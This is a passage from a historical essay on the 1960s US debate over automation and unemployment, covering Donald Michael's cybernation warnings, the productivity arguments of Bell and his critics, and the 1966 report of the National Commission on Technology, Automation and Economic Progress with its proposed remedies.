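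That is strong evidence against the idea that automation had already created a growing class of unemployable workers, but it does not cover everyone Michael was worried about. A teenager who has never had a job has no previous occupation or industry, and the figures do not include people who have given up looking for work.

### How fast the economy had to grow

Bell and his opponents used the same arithmetic. Total output equals output per man-hour, times hours per worker, times the number of workers. For small changes, the growth rates add up, so if hours stay the same, output has to grow about as fast as productivity and the labor force combined to keep unemployment from rising.

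Bell assumed a labor force of 70 million and productivity growth of 3 per cent, which requires about two million additional jobs a year. He expected the labor force to grow by 1.5 million a year, or 2.1 per cent. The two growth rates add up to 5.1 per cent, but Bell wrote that national output had to rise by 4.5 per cent a year and did not explain that estimate.

Falling hours account for about half of the gap. According to Greenberg, output per man-hour rose by 3.0 per cent a year from 1947 to 1962, but output per person rose by only 2.7 per cent because hours fell slightly. Subtracting the 0.3 difference lowers the requirement to 4.8. The rest of the gap probably comes from government workers. The 3 per cent applies only to the private economy, since statisticians could not measure productivity in government, and Greenberg noted that including the public sector would lower the rate. If the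 gain applies to 60 million of Bell's 70 million workers, it averages about 2.6 per cent across all of them, and the requirement falls to roughly 4.4. Bell's 4.5 is therefore reasonable, although it doesn't follow from the numbers he printed.

The choice of years matters more than either correction:

| Years | Productivity growth (per cent a year) | Output growth needed, hours steady | Output growth needed, hours falling by 0.3 |
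|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–47 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 1947–62 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 1960–63 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 1.6 points, or about 1.1 million jobs a year in a labor force of 70 million. Seligman had used the 3.6 per cent figure in *Commentary* to show that technology was speeding up, while the *Free Press* used it to show that computers had made little difference. Greenberg warned against drawing conclusions from one or two years and preferred averages of at least five. The years after 1960 were also a recovery. The low figure for 1909–47 is not a neutral baseline either, because it includes the early Depression, when productivity fell. The postwar rate looks ordinary next to the 1919–29 average of 2.9 per cent.

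Seligman and Bell both calculated that 3.6 million jobs were needed, but they disagreed about whether more spending could produce them. Seligman took 3.6 per cent of 60 million private workers, and Bell took 3 per cent of 70 million. Each got about 2.1 million jobs and added 1.5 million for young people entering the work force. Seligman doubted that spending would be enough, because the industries that were displacing workers, such as cars, steel and clothing, were mature and unlikely to sell much more. He also thought that a miner or packinghouse worker could not easily fill openings elsewhere. Bell answered that when employers needed people badly enough, in the Second World War and the Korean War, they had trained them or changed the work to suit them.

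### Michael's reply and Bell's rejoinder

Michael replied in The New York Review of Books on November 25, 1965. He argued that national averages "wash out" the exceptional places where cybernation had already affected workers, and that it would be surprising if cybernation showed up in such crude statistics at so early a stage. He quoted Wirtz's joke that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is comfortable on average. He also quoted Solomon Fabricant, an authority on productivity measurement, who had warned that the choice of five-year period matters and that the same national average could hide serious trouble if industries diverged.

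Michael added that no serious student of the subject expected most industries to be fully automated soon, and that unemployment would be desperate long before they were. Silberman's main fact is therefore no objection to Michael. Firms had spent ten years learning to use computers and still used them badly. As some firms improved, their competitors would have to do the same.

Michael said he had deliberately written "disrupt" and not "unemploy" because he meant some unemployment, but also radical changes in the content and status of the jobs people kept. He asked whether the United States could have full employment without a war, or even maintain its current level of employment without the weapons industry. Large public programs might not solve the problem, he said, because running them efficiently would encourage their managers to cybernate them too. This was gloomier than the pamphlet,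 which had treated public works as the most promising remedy.

In the same issue Leon Keyserling, formerly President Truman's chief economic adviser, agreed with Bell about structural unemployment but thought the economy would have to grow faster than Bell implied, because he expected the recent, faster productivity gains to continue or accelerate. He wanted public spending on slums, schools and health to produce that growth, and complained of a "veritable orgy of tax reduction".

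Bell's rejoinder was much ruder than his essay. He said that Michael had "waffled" and that the pamphlet had always been an inadequate basis for argument. He pointed out that Fabricant had also called productivity probably the best measure available, though not a good one, and had found "no acceleration, no revolutionary change" in it. Bell was right that if, as Michael wrote, no model could predict how quickly an industry would cybernate, that counted against Michael's own forecast too. Michael never named a statistic that would show the early effects he believed in. Bell at least cited insurance, where all the large and medium-sized companies had computers and both productivity and employment had risen.

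Bell's case was weaker on the study of 36 industries. Michael had asked about it and reported that everyone he consulted was mystified, because the study they knew had not set out to predict the effects of automation. Bell now wrote that it contained "no reference" to computers as likely to be useful in 16 industries. In August he had made the much stronger claim that the study found no likelihood of their being useful there. The department based the study largely on trade publications, company reports and government studies, and a lack of references to computers in those sources doesn't prove much.

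Bell had a better answer on war. West Germany, France, Britain, Japan and several smaller countries had enjoyed full employment for ten years without a war, and so had the United States while it was dismantling its forces after 1945. Bell argued that any modern government could do the same if it used its fiscal powers. But he also admitted that Washington had been extraordinarily slow to spend on housing, transport and schools, and Michael had cited that admission in support of his own view. By the end, the two men disagreed more about whether the country would ever accept such public spending than about what it could do.

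### Simon's technological radicalism

Bell recommended a new book, *The Shape of Automation*, by Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. He was much closer to Michael than to Silberman in believing that computers would become capable of revolutionary achievements in solving problems and making decisions, but he did not think they would put the population out of work.

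His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that each resource should be used where its relative advantage is greatest. In an example that Bell quoted, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time can therefore replace either a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation, so a firm will use the computer for bookkeeping. The share of bookkeepers among employees falls and the share of stenographers rises. Whether total employment rises or falls depends on demand. The example doesn't show what the stenographers will earn, and a bookkeeper who can't take dictation could still be left without work.

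In the spring of 1966 the economist Robert Heilbroner objected that automation would still bring unemployment or a glut of goods in the long run. Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that after half a century of technological advance at nearly the current pace, unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determined the level of employment. He expected average incomes to reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, growing about 3.5 per cent a year, and he did not think people would have trouble spending the money. In *The Automation Bogy*, an article in Dissent, Simon also named Michael first among the "criers of alarm", and Seligman replied in the same issue.

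The fall in unemployment was evidence against forecasts that automation would keep millions idle in the 1960s. It was less decisive against Michael, whose warning covered the twenty years to 1982. The United States was also fighting in Vietnam by 1966, so low unemployment that year did not show whether the country could reach full employment without a war. The economist Yale Brozen was unimpressed by forecasts that kept being postponed. In *Automation* (1966) he remarked that the "decade or more of ruin and despair" that Norbert Wiener had predicted in 1949 was at least 17 years late.

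### Young workers, job status and privacy

Silberman expanded his article into a book, *The Myths of Automation*, which disagreed with Michael by name. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that the share of blue-collar workers was rising and that youth unemployment came from the huge increase in the number of young people. The second argument bears directly on Michael's claim about workers whom nobody hires, because a surge of young applicants could raise youth unemployment even without automation. Automation could also have contributed, however, by reducing the number of openings.

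The critics had much less to say about the quality of jobs. Productivity and unemployment rates cannot show whether a middle manager has become a clerk. The federal survey offers some evidence in Bell's favor, because most of the few displaced employees kept their grade. But it covered three years in a growing organization, and it did not describe what happened to the work of people who stayed in their jobs. Seligman came to see this as the main harm, and Stabile (2008), in *Automation, workers and union decline*, describes how he put alienation, workers' loss of control over their work, at the center of his analysis.

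Bell also did not address Michael's fear that computers would put government beyond the understanding of most citizens. Ludwig came closest, though his concern was privacy. Americans were acquiring numbers for social security, bank interest, dividends and student records, and Ludwig thought too many people would be able to search the permanent "bank" where those numbers ended up. He wrote that an instant census might be a planner's dream but was also "a civil liberty nightmare".

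## What Congress asked for and what the commission concluded, 1962 to 1966

Congress had taken up automation more than six years before Michael's pamphlet appeared. In October 1955 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report held two weeks of hearings on it, as Keiper (2016) notes in *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation*. In *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the subcommittee said it was gratified that everyone seemed to welcome progress and that no witness had spoken against automation, according to an extract in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*.

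Michael quoted union testimony from hearings in 1955 and 1960. By 1961, after a second recession, Congress was more worried about unemployment. A House subcommittee on "Unemployment and the Impact of Automation" sat for twelve days that March and April. In March 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid to retrain unemployed workers. The pamphlet was then two months old and can hardly have influenced the act much.

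### The Senate bills and Michael's place in the record

In July 1963 Senator Jacob Javits of New York proposed a presidential commission on automation and employment, whose tasks would include finding out how overall unemployment related to the particular job losses that technology caused. In November Senator Philip Hart of Michigan proposed a different commission, which would look for civilian uses of new technology, especially technology from federal research, to meet communities' unmet needs. Two more bills followed in early 1964. Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania chaired the subcommittee that considered the bills. It held seven days of hearings in November and December 1963 and met again in July 1964. The eventual law combined Javits's and Hart's ideas, and its clause on unmet needs repeats Hart's bill almost word for word.

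Clark also hoped the commission would consider how disarmament might affect employment. The final mandate doesn't mention disarmament, perhaps because Johnson already had a committee on the economic effects of defense cuts. The White House had cited both that committee and the planned commission in its reply to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution.

There is little direct evidence that senators read Michael, and no sign that his work changed anyone's vote. A Library of Congress reading list on automation, printed with the July 1964 U.S. Senate hearing, includes his pamphlet under the name "Donald M. Michael". Many of the other entries have a sentence on the author's argument, but his has only a list of chapter headings. The Labor Department showed more interest, and its Manpower Administration published his *Cybernation and Social Change* in 1964, according to The Online Books Page's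 *Books by Donald N. Michael*.

Senators knew the general argument. Hubert Humphrey, who had introduced one of the 1964 bills, complained that year that laymen in politics gave three kinds of speeches about computers. The magazine article *Congress Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* lists them as speeches of awe, speeches about leisure, and speeches that amounted to "Good-bye jobs; hello breadlines."

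### Fourteen members and one year

Johnson signed the law on August 19, 1964. It gave the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress a year to assess the pace of technological change, describe the jobs that change would create and destroy, identify community needs that new technology could meet, and recommend what governments should do. Congress asked the commission to look only ten years ahead, so its assignment did not cover the later years of Michael's forecast, which ran to 1982.

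Howard Bowen, an economist and the president of the University of Iowa, chaired the commission. The other academics were Solow, Bell and Benjamin Aaron, a law professor. Reuther, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes, a past president of the Machinists, came from the unions. The business members were the heads of Polaroid and Texas Instruments, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power, and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and Robert Ryan, who ran smaller organizations. Whitney Young directed the National Urban League, a civil rights organization.

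The fourteenth seat was first held by John Snyder of U.S. Industries, the company that had agreed to pay Hayes's union "dues" on its machines. Snyder was the commission's most alarmed businessman, and Robinson described him as one of the most widely quoted proponents of the claim that machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week. He died in April 1965 and was replaced by Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, the largest computer company. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them.

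Bell was a member of the commission when he published his attack on the cybernation warning, and he relied on Solow for part of it. The commission's agreement with the two men is therefore not independent support for their view.

The commission's outside witnesses included Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology*, Armer (1965) argued that a manager could not say accurately what automation had done to his industry, because he could not run an experiment that changed only automation. This problem affects both sides of the debate over automation's effects. Armer also rejected any remedy that would reduce the country's total production.

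### Jobs and work

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress issued its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The report rejected two extremes, the belief that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. The passage named nobody, but the first description fits the Triple Revolution memorandum much better than it fits Michael's pamphlet.

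The commission found that the pace of change had increased, but not sharply. Using figures up to 1965, it put postwar productivity growth at 3.2 per cent a year, slightly above Bell's figure of 3 per cent. The union members pointed out that this was more than 50 per cent faster than before the war, but more than half of the acceleration again disappears when farms are left out.

Two studies of inventions gave the commission some evidence that did not depend on productivity. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations. Before the First World War, recognizing a discovery's commercial potential took about 30 years, and bringing it to market took another seven. After 1945, the two stages took nine and five years. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for new methods to spread faster than before. The samples are small, but both men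 found lags of about 14 years, so the commission concluded that most major discoveries likely to have a significant economic impact within ten years were already at an identifiable stage of commercial development. This reasoning is sound enough for a ten-year forecast but much weaker for a twenty-year one.

The commission attributed unemployment to too little aggregate demand, as Bell had. Output grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent from 1953 to 1960, while labor force growth rose from about 1 per cent a year to 1.5. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising after 1953. That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that faster growth would not also have raised productivity.

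The commission also wrote that productivity had been rising "more rapidly than usual" in the late 1950s. That is true only by comparison with the years before the war. The annual figures that Greenberg gave the U.S. Senate average about 2.6 per cent for 1953 to 1960, against 3 per cent for the postwar period as a whole. The mistake hurt the commission's own case, because productivity should have been growing unusually fast if automation had caused the high unemployment of those years.

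The commission wrote that "the basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." It meant that machines help determine which people lose their jobs, while total spending determines how many people are out of work and for how long. It compared the labor market to a line of workers ordered by how attractive they are to employers, who hire from the front and go further back only when they need more people. Workers with little schooling stand at the back, so they suffer most whenever demand is weak, whether or not machines have made their skills useless.

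The figures for 1965 fit this account. Unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 among high school graduates, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 among college graduates. The least educated gained most from the boom, when they should have gained least if machines had made them unemployable.

Michael had complained that national averages hid the damage, and the commission partly agreed. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of these, roughly five to seven million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely, though the commission did not say how many had lost them to machines. The greatest displacement was on farms, where the number of owners and workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The commission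 wrote that many of those who left "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto."

### The outlook to 1975

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for the commission that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. The bureau assumed an unemployment rate of 3 per cent and then estimated what kinds of work people would do, so the projection was not evidence that there would be enough jobs. The commission had told the bureau to assume that the public and its officials would not tolerate another period of slow growth.

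The breakdown by occupation is more informative, because it covers the workers Michael had expected machines to displace. The bureau expected 15 per cent more semiskilled machine operatives, 36 per cent more clerical workers, 23 per cent more managers and proprietors, and about the same number of unskilled laborers. (The commission printed 31 per cent for clerical workers, but the increase it reported, from 10.7 million to 14.6 million, is 36 per cent.)

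Governments, mostly state and local, would provide about 5.2 million, or 29 per cent, of the 17.7 million new wage and salary jobs outside farming. Michael had also expected public employment to grow.

The outlook for Black workers was bad. If nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate, or above 15 per cent even if national unemployment were only 3 per cent. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would still be about two and a half times the national rate. The commission also warned that there would be too few openings for people aged 14 to 24 unless employers changed whom they hired. Michael had worried most about these two groups.

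### Remedies the commission shared with the people it rejected

The commission's first recommendation was to keep total spending high through tax cuts, public spending or both, and to bring unemployment down to 3.5 per cent or less by the start of 1967. Michael had left tax cuts out of his survey of remedies.

The commission next wanted the government to act as employer of last resort for people who could not find work even in a good economy. It proposed a five-year program, starting with perhaps $2 billion for about 500,000 full-time jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and similar places, normally at no less than the federal minimum wage. It thought such places could eventually use 5.3 million people with limited skills. The memorandum had proposed spending at least $2 billion a year on public works.

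Michael had hoped that public works would stimulate the economy enough for private firms to rehire much of the work force. The commission instead left stimulus to fiscal policy and reserved its public jobs for the people employers would hire last, with training to help them move on. Half a million jobs would have employed about one in eight of the average number of people unemployed in 1964.

The commission's proposals on income were surprisingly close to the memorandum's. It suggested that Congress seriously study a "minimum income allowance" or negative income tax, and in its summary it went further, recommending a guaranteed floor under family income. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million poor received any public assistance, and those who did generally lost a dollar of aid for every dollar they earned. One of the cheaper schemes would pay families 14 per cent of their unused tax exemptions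 and deductions, at a cost of $2 billion a year. A family of five with an income of $500 would get at least $420. More generous versions would cost over $20 billion.

The reasons were different, however. The memorandum called for an income for everyone because it forecast that jobs would disappear. The commission thought nearly everyone should earn a living and wanted the allowance mainly for those who could not, such as the old, the disabled and families without a breadwinner. It said its concern was for economic progress, "not fear of technological change." A family could receive the same check under either proposal, but the memorandum's program would become much more expensive if its forecast came true.

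The commission recommended two free years of education beyond high school for everybody, better schools in poor areas, and full-year classes for disadvantaged children from the age of three, which would take 133,000 more teachers by 1970. The memorandum had also wanted more teachers. The commission wanted to expand retraining under the 1962 act, which it called still experimental in scale. Like Michael, it saw a limit to retraining. If there were too few jobs, it wrote, education would only move some people ahead of others in line.

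Michael and the memorandum had both favored some control over the introduction of machines, but the commission called a deliberate slowing of productivity "utterly self-defeating". It shared Michael's worry that forecasting might become a government monopoly. To prevent this, it suggested a permanent body of private citizens to discuss national goals and point out the costs of different choices. This body would give the public another set of experts, but that does not fully answer Michael's fear that most people could not judge between experts.

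### The members' comments and the first reviews

The unionists Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Hoffman and Young, signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. The five agreed that the problems of the next decade could be solved in economic terms, and blamed politics for the lack of a solution. That was close to the position Michael and Bell had reached at the end of their quarrel. The three unionists also asked for federal minimum standards for welfare payments until the income allowance was ready, and for "democratic national economic planning" without compulsion, on the model of Western Europe. Bell joined them on planning, which brought him nearer to Michael than his essays suggest. Sporn objected even to the citizens' body, because he thought it would be a select elite that would usurp public debate. He and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments thought the whole report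 gave technology too little credit.

In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised the commission's remedies as imaginative but attacked its diagnosis. His main argument was an analogy with horses. The United States had some 20 million horses in 1910, after decades of growth in both their numbers and their feed. A horses' commission in 1907 could have projected these trends and recommended more spending to keep every horse employed. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over the work. Output per horse on farms soared as horses disappeared, and no amount of deficit spending could have kept them employed.

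The comparison shows that rising employment in the past cannot guarantee it in the future, and that output per worker can be high even when there are hardly any workers. It is a less effective reply to the commission's account of 1953 to 1965, when people who had lost their jobs did find others once spending rose. The reviewer also acknowledged that people, unlike horses, can vote. He thought the real issue was how income would be divided between workers and the owners of machines, and that a negative income tax could offset labor's losses.

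He was right that the commission had no plan for keeping wages and prices steady while demand rose. But he wrote that it "meticulously avoids" the term "technological unemployment", which in fact appears in the first paragraph of its chapter on unemployment.

Congress enacted neither the income floor nor the five-year jobs program before the end of the decade.

### Unemployment in the 1960s and later judgments

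The official unemployment rate averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961, 5.5 in 1962, 5.7 in 1963, 5.2 in 1964 and 4.5 in 1965. It was 3.8 in both 1966 and 1967, 3.6 in 1968 and 3.5 in 1969. The country therefore missed the commission's target for the beginning of 1967, but unemployment kept falling while firms installed more computers.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the tax cut of early 1964. The unemployment rate was 5.4 per cent when the cut took effect and had dropped below 5 by January 1965, before the first American combat units landed in Vietnam. That part of the decline is the best evidence that the tax cut worked, although the economy was already recovering. After that, the effects of the tax cut and the war overlap. Bowen's introduction credited fiscal policy with the whole fall to about 4 per cent, while a later chapter said that policy and the war had "combined" to produce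 it. The war raised government spending, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labor force. Even so, the rates below 4 per cent are evidence against the idea that machines had already made millions of people unemployable, because employers hired many of them when demand was high enough.

Later writers have mostly sided with the commission. In *Automation Anxiety*, Akst (2013) called its report sensible and was struck by how wrong so many smart people had been in the 1960s. He thought automation had not changed the basic logic of the economy but had disproportionately harmed less-skilled workers. He cited the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for men without a high school diploma. The share of men outside the labor force tripled from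 1960 to 2009, to 18 per cent. Akst blamed trade as well as technology, and noted that some of the men who had left had retired early. The unemployment rate, by which the commission had asked the country to judge its policies, does not include men outside the labor force.

Akst gave the commission slightly too much credit for foreseeing this. He quoted its remark that technology might leave the unskilled and poorly educated "stranded" as though it were a finding. The commission had raised it as a question, said nobody could answer it with confidence, and then argued that the uneducated were falling behind mainly because everybody else was getting more schooling.

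The comparison with artificial intelligence has revived interest in the episode, though more in the guaranteed income than in the commission. *Is Automation Anxiety Cyclical?* (Brandler, 2026), a student project at Binghamton University, compares the income proposals of the 1960s with those of the 2020s and cites several scholars who regard anxiety about automation as cyclical.
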